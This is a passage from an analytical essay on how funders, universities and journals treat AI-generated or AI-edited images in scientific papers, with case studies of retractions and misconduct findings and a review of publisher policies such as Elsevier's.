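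In the most extreme case, an author prominently labels a blot as an AI-generated example and says that no experiment took place. This would be hard to call fabrication or falsification, even if every biologist in the field thought it bizarre to publish. Both require a false record, even when a paper departs from accepted practice. ORI's warning matters mainly when a disclosure is vague, incomplete or inconsistent with how the paper uses the image.

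Committees can often decide a case without knowing which program made an image. Experiments leave records, and the University of Arizona lists those that the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) mentions: purchasing records, intermediate files from figure processing, and logs of who entered a facility. If a paper shows a stained tissue sample, the laboratory should have bought the stain, and somebody should have used the microscope. If a committee finds no sign of the experiment, it has evidence of fabrication, however the image looks.

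These ordinary records are less useful when the experiment did take place and the doubt is about an edit. The evidence may be in a chat history on an employee's phone, a browser session or an account with an AI company. Ankura points out that an institution may struggle to find and recover this material after an allegation. ORI has not specified which AI-related files researchers should keep, but the University of Arizona tells its staff to keep copies of all chat logs.

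Ankura, a consulting firm with some interest in finding gaps that clients might pay to fill, lists other matters that ORI left to institutions. There is no standard format for disclosure, no threshold for how reliable a detector must be, and no method for judging practices that are still changing. The lack of such a method is a serious gap. A committee in 2027 may have to judge a figure from 2024, when researchers in the field had barely discussed generative edits. If the field had no accepted practice then, it will be difficult to show a significant departure from one, at least for small edits. A wholly invented experiment does not raise this problem, because no field has ever accepted that.

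### The NIH notice and the word "may"

On May 14, 2026, three months before the guidance, NIH and ORI staff published reminders about AI in NIH-supported research. Their list of situations that might raise concerns includes "Altering images with AI without full disclosure, which may constitute data falsification". It also includes generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, which "could constitute fabrication or falsification".

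The "may" is partly ordinary legal caution, since no agency can decide a case in advance and each needs proof of what the researcher did and of their state of mind. But it also covers a gap between the notice and the regulation. Under the regulation, changing data is falsification only if it makes the research record inaccurate, a condition the notice's sentence omits. A researcher who used generative fill to cover a speck of dust in an empty corner of an image and did not mention it would fit that sentence, because they altered an image with AI without full disclosure. Whether this is falsification depends on whether the corner was part of the data being reported.

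One defensible answer is that the image is still accurate, because the paper's claim concerned the cells, which are unchanged. Another is that any invented patch makes a micrograph inaccurate, because a micrograph is a record of everything in the frame, including the background. The notice does not settle the question. Even on the stricter view, to find misconduct a committee would have to decide that covering a dust speck was a *significant* departure from accepted practice, which seems unlikely in a field where people routinely clean backgrounds.

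NIH and ORI also write in the notice that researchers may commit misconduct when they intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI "in a manner that deviates from accepted research practices". This, too, is looser than the regulation, which requires a significant departure as well as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The looseness is understandable in a reminder to scientists, but a university that copied the sentence into its policy would define misconduct more broadly than the regulation does.

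NIH and ORI do not define "full disclosure" either, but their advice to researchers gives some idea of what they mean. They advise authors to describe clearly which AI tools they used and how, to include this in the methods so that others can reproduce the work, and to disclose any specific image-editing processes. The last recommendation applies to Photoshop as much as to a chatbot, which fits the view that the tool should not matter.

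An author could follow this advice and still leave readers unable to check the image, because the program's name and the prompt are not enough to reproduce a generative edit exactly. For a primary research image, disclosure is full only if it marks the edited region and includes the raw image. NIH and ORI do not ask for this. Without an agreed minimum, an author can claim that one sentence about AI counts as disclosure, and a critic can reply that it was not full.

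The August guidance rejects another possible reading of the phrase, that an author who discloses everything is safe. The notice also rejects it in a way, because it tells researchers to find out whether a journal allows disclosed AI use or prohibits AI-generated images altogether. An author can satisfy a funder by disclosing an edit, and *Science* can still reject the paper.

### Naming AI in the definition

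The National Science Foundation (NSF) has gone further than ORI by naming AI in its definition of misconduct. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* reproduces the new text, which applies to awards made on or after December 8, 2025. Research misconduct still means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, but the definition now says a person may commit it directly or "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", such as AI-based tools.

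The new wording probably changes very little in law. It only describes how someone can commit one of the three existing offences. Using an AI tool without fabricating, falsifying or plagiarising anything is still outside the definition. The requirement about state of mind is also unchanged.

The start date supports the same conclusion. If the old definition had not covered AI, a scientist with an NSF award from early 2025 could have published a micrograph invented with a chatbot without committing misconduct. Nobody has suggested this. The Public Health Service regulation does not have NSF's extra phrase, but ORI still treats AI-generated data as possible fabrication.

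The wording does stop a researcher from blaming the program, and Resnik and Hosseini have recommended a clarification with the same aim. The excuse was never a good one, but a text that rules it out is useful in a dispute over a person's career. The mention of "other persons" likewise stops an author from blaming somebody paid to produce the figures. Naming AI may also warn scientists, who are more likely to read the terms of their grant than a legal analysis.

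### Standards set in advance

Spector-Bagdady's case for rules set in advance is also the most thorough criticism of relying on existing definitions. A system that punishes misconduct after the fact works only if somebody notices the false data and can prove what happened. She traces the system to a time when scientists were very confident that somebody would notice. In 1981, when Congress held its first hearing on research misconduct, the director of the NIH argued that science contained its own "ultimate correctives". A year later, a committee of American medical colleges wrote that the main deterrent to fraud was "the overwhelming probability that fraudulent data will be detected soon".

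This confidence persisted even after John Darsee, a Harvard cardiologist, was exposed for fabricating data in many publications. Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had published two of Darsee's retracted papers, wrote that editors had to assume authors were honest. He thought that asking authors for their primary data would "probably poison the air". Journals now routinely ask for raw images during screening, so editors have already given up much of this attitude.

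Spector-Bagdady argues that generative AI removes clues that investigators once relied on. They settled earlier cases by reading handwritten laboratory notebooks. In 2020 a team published papers on Covid-19 treatments in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, supposedly using records from 671 hospitals on six continents. The World Health Organization paused clinical trials involving thousands of patients in response. The papers were discredited when other researchers asked questions and the lead authors admitted that they had never seen the data. But in a later experiment, published in *JAMA Ophthalmology*, researchers had a language model invent a dataset that showed one operation to be better than another, and it looked authentic to experts. A dishonest team could now produce a fabricated dataset when sceptics ask to see the evidence.

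The 2020 case shows why she wants institutions to be able to act sooner, since the trials were harmed before anyone had established anything. But a standard on AI may not have prevented it, because the authors ignored the most basic existing standard, which is to look at one's data.

The best reply is that the existing system already allows such standards, because university and funder policies can inform what counts as accepted practice. If a university requires its laboratories to mark every generative edit and keep the raw image, researchers know the standard before they make a figure. A committee can later use the requirement to show that a researcher who hid an edit departed from accepted practice.

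This reply is limited because an advance standard cannot support a federal misconduct finding against someone who hid an edit that turns out to be harmless. But journals and universities could still penalise that author under their own rules, and funders could make disclosure a condition of the grant. Much of Spector-Bagdady's proposal could therefore work without changing the definition of misconduct.

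Existing advice on disclosure is not yet consistent enough to serve as such a standard. Resnik and Hosseini's disclosure scheme, which the University of Arizona reproduces, requires researchers to disclose AI that generates images for a paper or helps to visualise data. It considers disclosure unnecessary when AI is part of a larger system and does not generate content or make research decisions. ORI recommends identifying *any* generative AI tool, including in cases where the scheme makes disclosure optional or unnecessary. The University of Arizona has noticed the mismatch and tells its staff to disclose when in doubt.

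### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

European bodies also start from the existing offences, but they say more about concealment. ALLEA, a federation of European academies, revised its European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity in 2023. As quoted in *Research integrity*, the Code states that misconduct is "traditionally defined as fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism", much as in the United States. The Code also treats "hiding the use of AI or automated tools in the creation of content" as a violation of research integrity, as Resnik and Hosseini (2024) note in *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*.

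The American definition has no provision against hiding the use of AI. Under the European wording, an author who conceals that a model drew a figure has done something wrong even if the figure is accurate, and "content" is broad enough to include a diagram. This is close to what Tang and Spector-Bagdady want. But the wrong is hiding the tool, so the Code doesn't support a ban on using it. "Hiding" also suggests a deliberate act, so an author who forgot to mention a program would have a reasonable defence.

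The European Commission publishes separate guidelines on generative AI, which it revises as the technology changes. It announced the latest edition on October 16, 2026, in *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research updated*. The recommendations in *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) are non-binding, and the Commission describes them as "not new requirements, or separate standards for AI-assisted research" but a translation of current expectations. The Commission's view matches ORI's, though the Commission has no power to make findings of misconduct against individual American or European scientists.

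In a footnote to the previous edition, from May 2026, the European Commission wrote that researchers "do not use generative AI to falsify, alter or manipulate original research data", which applies directly to images. "Alter" here probably means a change that makes the data false, because the Commission offered the sentence as an example of the rule against fabricated, falsified and plagiarised content and referred readers to the European Code for details. Read alone, the word would rule out even a disclosed reduction of noise in a scan. For legitimate uses, the Commission asked researchers in the same edition to report in the methods section any generative AI that meaningfully shaped the results.

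The Commission also asked research organisations to create an atmosphere where scientists can disclose AI use without fear of adverse effects. A rule like Thorp's would work against this, and ORI's guidance does too, though less strongly. Under that guidance, disclosure doesn't guarantee protection, so researchers may decide it is safer to stay silent, although their silence can also become evidence.

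The UK Committee on Research Integrity's *How might AI affect Research Integrity* describes generative AI as the research system's next "stress test". The committee proposes to respond with the five principles of an existing national agreement on research integrity: honesty, transparency, rigour, accountability, and care and respect. A fake micrograph plainly violates these principles, but they are too general to help an editor decide what to do about the dust speck.

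Chinese authorities have been using ordinary misconduct procedures for suspected AI images, as the investigation of the Changsha cancer paper shows. Some Chinese scientists nevertheless want new norms. For *AI时代，我们需要什么样的学术规范*, a feature in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, 崔, 陈 and 王 (2026) interviewed five researchers about AI. One of them, Liu Xiaoming of Xi'an Jiaotong University, reviews papers on finding anomalies in data. Liu became suspicious of a manuscript because its traffic measurements formed textbook-smooth curves, while real sensors produce errors and gaps. Liu asked for the original sampling rate and how missing values had been treated, and the authors avoided the question.

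Liu says that older data fraud usually meant tampering with real measurements, which tended to leave traces. Now, Liu says, authors more often use AI to "rebuild" real data by removing noise, filling gaps and smoothing out jumps. Each point looks reasonable, but the data as a whole no longer reflect what happened. Authors can do the same to a micrograph. The American definition already covers this as falsification if the authors present the rebuilt data as measurements. But scientists have always removed some noise and filled some gaps, so a committee can only call the AI version a significant departure if the field has agreed how much of this it will accept.

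## The case for graded responses, and what happened in published cases

Breaches of a journal's AI rules range from a missing disclosure statement to an invented experiment, and supporters of graded responses think the penalty should vary accordingly. They accept that inventing an experiment is misconduct, but for most lesser breaches they would prefer a correction, training, or a retraction that blames nobody. They have little disagreement with ORI, which also doesn't treat the use of AI as misconduct in itself. They are mainly concerned with what journals and universities should do about breaches that ORI's definition of misconduct leaves out.

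Grove's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (June 2026) described fierce disagreements over new schemes to punish researchers for retractions and for references invented by AI. Jim Miller, a professor, compared listing an invented reference to driving three miles an hour over the limit. Miller said it was "a speeding ticket" and shouldn't mean the death penalty.

The comparison with speeding works for images up to a point. Most people would agree that covering a speck of dust is a minor offence and deleting a tumour is a serious one. But editors have no agreed way to measure how serious an edit is, as police do for a car's speed, so two journals could treat the same figure very differently.

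Journals can already respond without alleging misconduct. A correction is enough if the findings still stand. If they don't, the journal can retract the paper and state that the cause was an error. The university can require training or closer supervision without finding anyone guilty.

The schemes Grove describes could undermine this system. If employers punish scientists for retractions regardless of the cause, a scientist who discovers an honest mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it.

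*Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety*, an opinion article in Times Higher Education, makes a related case for normalising disclosure "without treating every AI use as misconduct". It recommends a short statement of which tool the author used, for what task and at what stage, and how they checked the output. Editors should step in when the declared process doesn't match the substance of the paper. For a micrograph, there would be a mismatch if the methods section described a microscope but the authors could not produce any file from it.

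Some Chinese editors and scholars take a similar view. *AI让论文更好写* (王, 2026), a feature in *China Youth Daily*, quotes Gao Yandong, a researcher at a public-policy institute in Zhejiang, who would ask whether AI replaced research work that the author should have done and whether it misled anyone. Gao says that before punishing a researcher, institutions need sufficient evidence and must let the person explain and respond. E Haihong, a computer scientist in Beijing who builds tools for finding problematic papers, thinks authors may use AI for flowcharts and diagrams if they declare it. But E wants editors to be able to spot an AI-generated pathology image that should have come from a real patient.

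The case for graded responses is also practical. According to the same feature, submissions to IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics journals, rose 55% in three years, while the share good enough to send to reviewers fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. A misconduct investigation takes a committee weeks or months, so investigating every undeclared diagram would delay work on suspected fraud.

The obvious weakness of a graded system is that anyone can claim not to have known the rule. Journals can reduce this problem by asking every author at submission whether they used AI on any image. An author who answers "no" can't easily plead ignorance later. Keeping editors consistent is harder, because editors who rely on judgement may treat a famous laboratory more leniently than an unknown one, and Thorp's flat ban is better in this respect.

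### The Frontiers article and the publisher's interest

The publisher Frontiers made the case for a graded approach most directly in a June 26, 2026 article, *AI in research*, subtitled "why we need to stop treating every AI-related issue as misconduct". The article starts from the premise that researchers now use AI routinely while the boundaries of acceptable use remain unclear. If so, some authors will cross a boundary without realising it, and it would be unfair to treat them like people who set out to deceive.

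Four days later, Frontiers' director of research integrity, Vicario (2026), called AI "a powerful accelerant of research misconduct at scale" in *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review*. Vicario was writing about paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers in bulk and sell authorship, and argued that publishers need AI tools to catch them. Together, the two articles suggest a distinction between organised fraud, which publishers should pursue hard, and individual authors who get the rules wrong.

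Frontiers charges authors a fee for each article it publishes, so it would lose money if strict rules drove them to other publishers. It has also spent the past year promoting wider use of AI in publishing. In December 2025 it announced in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* that 53% of reviewers use AI tools, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers. Library Learning Space reports that in April 2026 the company released guidance intended to go beyond "allowed / not allowed" rules.

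Publishers have conflicting interests, however. When a bad figure gets into print, a publisher may find it convenient to call the authors guilty of misconduct, because this draws attention away from the editors and reviewers who let it through. Frontiers has faced this situation, having published a widely ridiculed AI image.

### The rat in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*

The review article with the notorious rat, published in February 2024, was about the stem cells that produce sperm. The rat had impossibly large genitals, and most of the labels around it were not words. The article's diagrams of cell signalling had the same fault. Readers noticed at once and shared the pictures widely on social media. Northwestern University's *Research Integrity in the Age of AI* uses the case to warn staff that a manuscript can look "polished and authoritative" until somebody examines it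 closely.

The authors disclosed in the article that the images came from Midjourney, an image generator. According to Frontiers, a reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for changes, but the authors had not responded and the journal had published the article anyway. Frontiers retracted it three days after publication because it did not meet the journal's standards of rigour. The journal did not accuse the authors of misconduct.

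That seems right under the federal definition. The authors were certainly careless and perhaps reckless, but they reported no observations in their diagrams.

Retraction was still a severe response, since no result depended on the pictures. The journal could have removed the diagrams and kept the text. The best argument for retracting the whole article is that anyone who had read it carefully would have taken those figures out, so readers had no reason to trust that anyone had checked the rest. The case also counts against the view that disclosure is enough, because the image of the rat was wrong even though the paper named the tool that made it.

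### The ruler in the *New England Journal of Medicine*

On April 18, 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published a short report in its clinical images series about an 87-year-old man whose lungs had been damaged in a forest fire. The photograph showed black, branching "casts", which are solid plugs shaped like the airways they came from, with a tape measure along the top. The striking picture attracted news coverage.

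Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. A commenter on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, pointed out that the tape began at 30 or 40 and that the numbers after it were out of order. The corresponding author replied that the tape had been crooked because the photograph was taken during an emergency, and that the authors had only straightened it. They apologised for not disclosing the change. The corresponding author also wrote that they had sent NEJM the original images and the patient's records, and that the clinical conclusions were unaffected.

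The journal retracted the report on April 29. In the notice, the authors said they had used an AI tool to move the ruler to the top of the image. They said they had been "unaware of Journal policies on image manipulation" and therefore wished to retract. The notice contains no allegation of misconduct, and Retraction Watch does not mention an investigation by either of the authors' hospitals.

The corresponding author also told Retraction Watch that the scale was accurate and that repositioning the ruler had caused the "slight disorder of the numbers". This explanation is hard to accept, because rotating or moving a ruler in an ordinary image editor leaves its numbers in the same order. The model had probably drawn a new ruler that resembled the old one. The author may have believed the explanation, since people who ask a chatbot to move something naturally assume that it will. The author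 added that the team could easily have used AI to fix the numbers but had left them alone to keep the data "authentic and traceable".

### Would a correction have been enough for NEJM?

Another reader thought the authors had made an honest mistake and wondered whether a correction with the unmodified image would have been more proportionate. This suggestion has a lot in its favor. The authors said they had already handed over the raw image. If it showed the same casts beside a crooked ruler, the medical finding was intact, and publishing the image would have fixed the only known fault. Doctors would have kept a record of an unusual injury and could have compared the two pictures to judge the edit for themselves, which they can't do from a retraction notice.

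A correction would also have treated the authors differently from people who invent data. This was NEJM's first retraction since the discredited Covid-19 paper of 2020, and readers who see only the word "retracted" can't tell the two cases apart.

The argument for retraction begins with the ruler. Readers used it to judge the size of the casts, which was part of the information in the picture. If the model drew each centimetre 10% too long, a cast that was really 11 centimetres long would appear to measure 10. Nothing suggests that the authors wanted to mislead anyone, but nobody could rely on the scale once a model had redrawn it.

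The edit also made readers doubt the rest of the photograph. One commenter asked how anyone could trust the casts if the authors had used AI on the scale. Another thought the casts looked too sturdy and too uniform in colour to be real. These are only impressions, but the worry is reasonable, because some AI tools redraw a whole picture when a user asks for one small change. The journal might have been able to correct a single figure in a long paper with a dozen, but this photograph was nearly the whole publication.

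The authors admitted the edit only after a stranger noticed it. According to the notice, they asked for the retraction themselves, so it isn't clear that NEJM refused them anything milder.

A correction would have been enough if NEJM had compared the raw image with the published one and found that only the ruler differed. The notice's main defect is that it does not say whether the editors made that comparison or what they found. If only the ruler differed, the journal could also have retracted the flawed version and published a corrected one in its place, a compromise some medical journals already offer. That would have acknowledged that the published photograph was unreliable without discarding the case. If the raw image differed in other ways, a retraction alone would not have been enough, and the hospitals should have investigated.

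### The watermark in the *Journal of Membrane Science*

In June 2026, Chinese media reported that a figure in a *Journal of Membrane Science* paper carried the watermark of Doubao, a chatbot made by the Chinese company ByteDance. The paper, published in May, describes a very fine filter for recovering lithium. ScienceNet's weekly news roundup, *教师论文图片被指有豆包AI水印，兰州大学回应* (2026), reports that the watermark was in the lower right corner of the second figure. It also mentions suspected reuse of images.

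Global Times' *Lanzhou University launches investigation into its faculty member's paper* (2026) describes the official response. On June 27 the journal announced that it was investigating a complaint. The complaint raised two separate questions: whether the authors had fabricated, falsified or manipulated images, and whether they had disclosed their use of AI as the journal requires. Lanzhou University, where the first author works, opened its own investigation the same day and promised "zero tolerance" of research misconduct. The paper was still online on June 28. Neither report includes an explanation from the authors.

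No outcome had been reported by early December 2026, so the claims against the authors remain allegations.

The watermark is better evidence than most detectors provide, because it suggests which program produced the file. But it doesn't show what the program did. If the authors asked Doubao to draw a diagram of ions passing through a filter, they may only have failed to disclose it, which a correction could fix. Elsevier, the journal's publisher, treats explanatory images more leniently than images used as evidence. If the authors asked Doubao to make a microscope picture of the filter's surface, they invented an observation. They could also have uploaded a genuine picture to have its labels translated, in which case somebody would need to compare the published image with the original.

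Any reuse of images would be a separate problem. A paper that used one picture to represent two different samples could be seriously misleading even if AI had nothing to do with it. The journal was sensible to separate the complaint about the data from the one about disclosure, because each could lead to a different response.

### The twelve-division ruler in the *Journal of Translational Medicine*

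The Changsha case has moved much faster. When 熊 and 冯 reported on it on November 17, 2026, the hospital had only begun to look into the cancer paper, which had appeared online the previous December. Apart from the rulers, readers had noticed that the authors' address gave the province as "Human" instead of Hunan and that the postcode ended in a letter. 冯 (2026) adds in *中南大学通报附属医院3篇论文争议* that some readers thought the mouse tumours' shapes contradicted basic biology. None of this proved that AI had made the pictures, and the misspelt address could easily have been a typing error.

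Two days later, Central South University, to which the hospital belongs, announced that it had found misconduct. Experts had checked the laboratory records, raw data and submission records and interviewed the people involved, and a university committee had reviewed the results. The university concluded that the paper contained fabricated or falsified research data and figures. It also found improper authorship and a breach of research ethics rules. It found fabricated or falsified data in two other papers as well, both published in 2026.

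The university lowered the professional grade of the *Journal of Translational Medicine* paper's first and corresponding authors, according to its notice, which the *Beijing News* published. It also barred them from promotion and from recruiting graduate students for five years, and from taking on publicly funded research for ten. Two authors on one of the other papers received five-year bans, and the remaining authors got a formal warning talk. The university set the penalties for all three papers together, so it isn't possible to say how much of the punishment was for the pictures with the odd rulers.

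The notice does not mention AI. The newspaper called the affair an "AI paper dispute" in its headline, but the university neither confirmed nor rejected the suspicion that a model had made the images. The experts compared the paper with the laboratory's records, as ORI recommends in such cases, which gave the university grounds for a finding whatever tool the authors had used. The case therefore supports the view that existing rules are sufficient, although the rules here were Chinese and the notice did not discuss anyone's state of mind.

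The speed of the decision is harder to judge. Investigations under the US rule can take months, whereas Central South University announced its conclusions two days after the hospital said it was looking into the matter. If the laboratory had no records of the experiments, a few days might have been enough. But the university did not publish its evidence, identify the false figures or say who had made them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the four people had a fair chance to defend themselves, or whether the ten-year bans were proportionate.

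Neither report of the finding mentions a decision by the journal. The journal's publisher, Springer Nature, was cautious about such cases in *What's changing in AI & research integrity*, its reflections on a 2026 conference. One of its integrity advisers stressed the importance of "not jumping to conclusions" about possible AI misuse and of looking carefully at a file's metadata, which records how and when the file was made.

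### Harm and severity across the four cases

| Case | Role of the image | Effect on the evidence | Journal's response | Misconduct finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat, 2024 | Explanatory | None, since no result depended on it | Retraction after three days | None |
| NEJM ruler, April 2026 | Primary research image | Scale unreliable; authors say the casts are unaltered | Retraction after 11 days | None |
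| Membrane watermark, June 2026 | Not established | Not established | Investigation | None; university investigation opened |
| Twelve-division ruler, November 2026 | Primary research images | University found data and figures fabricated or falsified | No decision reported by November 20 | Yes, by the university, without mention of AI |

The journals' responses did not match the harm. Frontiers retracted a paper whose bad pictures had no bearing on any result, while the paper with the proven fabrication or falsification had no reported retraction when its authors were already facing ten-year bans. The different roles of journals and universities help explain this. The first two journals could see the fault on the page and act within days, and NEJM's authors had agreed to the retraction. The Changsha finding depended on laboratory records that only the university could obtain.

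The universities' responses fit the graded view better. Nobody appears to have opened a misconduct investigation over the rat image or the NEJM photograph, and the heavy penalties went to people whom a committee had found responsible for false data. But these are four cases under different rules in different countries, and nobody designed the responses as a system.

These four cases are also an unusual sample. Readers found the problem in all of them after peer reviewers had failed to stop it, and the clues were easy to see: nonsense labels, scrambled numbers, a company's watermark and a ruler with too many divisions. A skilled forger would have avoided all of these. Li (2026), in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, suspects that the known cases are "just the tip of the iceberg" and worries most about realistic images that distort some small detail.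 The mildest cases are probably missing too, because an editor who spots an undeclared edit before publication can have the authors replace the figure without anyone else finding out.

Li favours openness over restriction, and wants authors to say whether a picture is an observation, a simulation or an illustration, and how they verified it. That would have helped with the NEJM photograph, because if the authors had told the editors about the ruler on submission, the journal could have asked for the crooked original and printed that.

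## What journals forbid, allow and require authors to disclose

No major publisher lets researchers use AI to invent an observation. Publishers disagree about smaller uses, such as drawing a diagram or brightening a photograph, and about whether disclosure makes these acceptable. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist in Copenhagen who studies the policies, told *Nature* in 2026 that journals' guidance on AI is rarely specific, according to a reprint of the article in Dementia Researcher. Elsevier, Springer Nature and the JAMA Network (the journals grouped around the *Journal of the American Medical Association*) issued more detailed rules between June and August that year.

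### How the first bans changed

Thorp's ban at *Science* lasted less than a year in its original form. In November 2023 the journals' publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), began letting authors use AI in their research and in writing and presenting their papers. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that authors had to mention the AI in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and to disclose the tool, its version and the full prompt. Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, described their first approach as "very restrictive" and said the new one reflected changes at several editors' organisations.

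The revision barely changed the rule on images. Times Higher Education reported that authors could now include AI-written "text and figures", but the guidelines it quoted still barred AI-generated images and other multimedia without explicit permission from the editors. Editors would decide case by case and might allow such material, for example, in a paper about AI. Slides by AAAS editors describe the revision in the same way. The journals added that their position on images might change as copyright law and industry standards developed.

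In June 2023 *Nature* refused to publish any image, illustration or video made with generative AI but accepted text from language models if authors documented it, according to Artnet News' *Scientific Journal ‘Nature’ Says No to Publishing A.I.-Generated Images and Videos*. The Publication Plan's *No artificial ingredients* (2023) lists the journal's concerns as transparency, attribution, privacy and copyright.

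Copyright, rather than research integrity, explains why these bans covered harmless diagrams. A cartoon of a cell cannot misreport an experiment, but the publisher may be liable for printing it if the model has copied an illustrator's work. Because legal caution was part of the motive, the bans alone do not prove that scientists regard AI images as dishonest.

*Science* now sets its rules use by use. Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that checks manuscripts before submission, summarises them:

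- Authors may not use AI to generate or edit figures "for illustrative purposes only" unless an editor agrees.
- They may use it to edit or format visualisations of their data, if they name the model and version in the acknowledgements.
- They must describe any AI that generated or analysed data in the methods section.
- They may not present AI-generated content as though it were original research from another source.

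Authors may use AI to restyle a chart that supports the main finding, but not to draw a decorative cell beside it. Copyright is again the likely reason the decoration is treated more strictly, since a plot of the author's own measurements is unlikely to copy an artist's work. The rules are also consistent with Thorp's January 2026 statement that authors may not use AI to create figures, because the permission for charts covers only editing and formatting.

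*Science* also forbids selective manipulation of any part of a digital image, with or without AI. A researcher who covers a speck of dust with Photoshop's clone tool would therefore break the journal's rules.

According to Manusights, the current guidelines of the *Science* journals no longer include the 2023 ban's statement that a breach is scientific misconduct. The journals now warn only that editors may decline to proceed with a manuscript if the authors used AI inappropriately, and they handle integrity concerns under the procedures of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors. Šabanović and Tiwari nevertheless repeated the 2023 statement in a university newsletter and applied it to Springer Nature as well as *Science*, although Springer Nature's published AI rules do not contain it.

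### A shared vocabulary for AI use

Publishers have tried to agree on terms for describing AI use, though not on rules. In 2024 STM, the trade association of academic publishers, set up a group to classify how authors use AI to prepare manuscripts. The group included staff from Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and the BMJ Group. According to *Classifying AI Use in Manuscript Preparation* (2025), a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, the group published a draft in May 2025 and asked for comments. The final version, STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), came out that September.

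The classification has nine uses, three of which concern figures. One is making or editing images purely for illustration. The group's example is a picture of people farming in an ancient society, which a human artist might otherwise have drawn. Another is making or refining visualisations of real data, such as graphs and tables. Ordinary statistical software does not count. The third is presenting AI-generated content as original data from a non-machine source. This covers a made-up western blot, but not a paper that studies the output of image generators, because the generated pictures are its data.

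STM leaves each publisher to decide which uses to allow. It asks publishers to say whether authors must declare a use only to the editors or also to readers, and whether authors must report the exact prompts. The classification is neutral on all but one of the figure uses. For that one, a footnote cites STM's 2023 guidelines, which recommended prohibiting AI content that is presented as original data.

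Several policies now use this vocabulary. *Science*'s categories closely follow STM's wording, and JMIR Publications, which publishes the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, cites the STM document as a guide to disclosure.

But the classification has no clear place for the most disputed kind of image, a genuine micrograph that somebody has edited with AI. Such an image is evidence, so it doesn't count as purely illustrative. STM describes false original data as content generated "wholesale" with no basis in real research, which excludes an edited micrograph. The remaining category, visualisations, includes "correction" and "editing", but its examples are graphs and tables. An author who removed a cell from a micrograph with generative fill could choose that category and appear to have only restyled a chart. The scheme would work better with a separate category for altering primary research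 images.

### Elsevier's categories

Elsevier has made that separation. Its earlier policy treated nearly all images alike, and a journal at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran still uses the same wording in its *Generative AI policies*. Authors may not use AI to create or alter any image in a manuscript, which includes "enhancing, obscuring, moving, removing, or introducing a specific feature". They may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance if this hides nothing in the original. They may use AI on images only as part of the research method, for example to help produce or interpret a medical scan. They must then describe the tool well enough for others to reproduce the work, and editors can ask for the images as they were before the AI changed them.

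Elsevier replaced this with a longer policy, *Generative AI policies for journals*, which it updated in June 2026 and announced in August. The rules for authors now depend on the figure's role.

**Explanatory images.** Authors may use AI to help make flow charts, timelines, schematic drawings and similar figures. They have to name the tool and version in the caption, say how they used it, and mention it again in the article's general statement about AI. They are also responsible for checking that the picture is accurate. The notorious rat figure, which was credited to Midjourney, would have met the disclosure requirement in spirit but failed the accuracy requirement.

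Authors may use AI to make a plot, chart or heatmap only if the figure comes directly from the data by a reproducible method and they describe that method in the methods section. They may therefore use a chatbot to write the script that draws a survival curve, because readers can rerun the script, but they may not use an image generator to draw the curve itself.

The condition also affects the common advice that researchers plot their data themselves and then ask AI to make the figure look better. Marc-Oliver Gewaltig, who co-founded an academic-writing company, recommends this in the article reprinted by Dementia Researcher. It should be acceptable at an Elsevier journal if the AI changes the plotting code. If the AI redraws the finished picture, the author would struggle to call the method reproducible, even if the new chart looks right.

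**Graphical abstracts.** A graphical abstract is a single picture that summarises a paper, usually on its web page. Elsevier doesn't allow authors to make one with a general-purpose image generator. It recommends dedicated illustration tools such as BioRender, because they supply ready-made icons with clear licences. An author can therefore use a chatbot-drawn diagram in the introduction but not as the graphical abstract. Because Elsevier's stated reason is licensing, a breach would have little to do with research integrity. AI-generated cover art needs permission from both the editor and the publisher.

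**Primary research images.** Elsevier clearly intends its strictest rule for micrographs, blots, scans and patient photographs, but the rule's main sentence is badly drafted. Authors must not use AI "to create or alter images that represent primary observed or experimental data", and the sentence continues "that were not directly obtained in the research".

Read literally, those last eight words limit the ban to data that the researchers never obtained. An author could then use AI to alter a blot from a real experiment, though not to generate one for an experiment that nobody did. It would be remarkable to allow this, since altering a real blot is a standard way to falsify a result.

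The next sentence in the policy rules it out by including changes to brightness, contrast or colour balance in the ban. Elsevier says authors should make these changes only with "established image processing software". Only an existing image can be adjusted in these ways, so the ban must cover real images. Elsevier's answers to frequently asked questions also support the stricter reading. They repeat the ban without the eight words and list altering microscopy images, western blots or patient images as an inappropriate use, and a summary table marks AI in primary research images as "Not permitted".

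The wording still matters because the public announcement, *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, repeats the ambiguous sentence and omits the one about brightness. An author who read only the announcement could honestly conclude that light AI editing of a real micrograph was allowed. If that author were later accused of misconduct, they could reasonably cite the confusing text in their defence, a problem Elsevier could remove by deleting eight words.

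Elsevier's new policy is stricter about brightness adjustments than the old one, which didn't specify what software to use. However, Elsevier does not define "established" software. Photoshop presumably qualifies, but it now has AI features that remove defects and enhance pictures, and an author may not know which of its features are generative.

The exception for research methods remains. A hospital that uses AI to build scans from faint signals can publish them if the methods section names the model, version and maker and describes its use in enough detail to reproduce. Such use may be hard to distinguish from forbidden editing. A noise-reducing model is part of the method if a laboratory runs all its micrographs through it before measuring them, but a student who runs one finished figure through it because the background looks grainy is altering the image. The software and even the resulting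 pixels could be identical in both cases, so the distinction depends on whether the laboratory planned the step, applied it to every image and reported it.

### Medical journals

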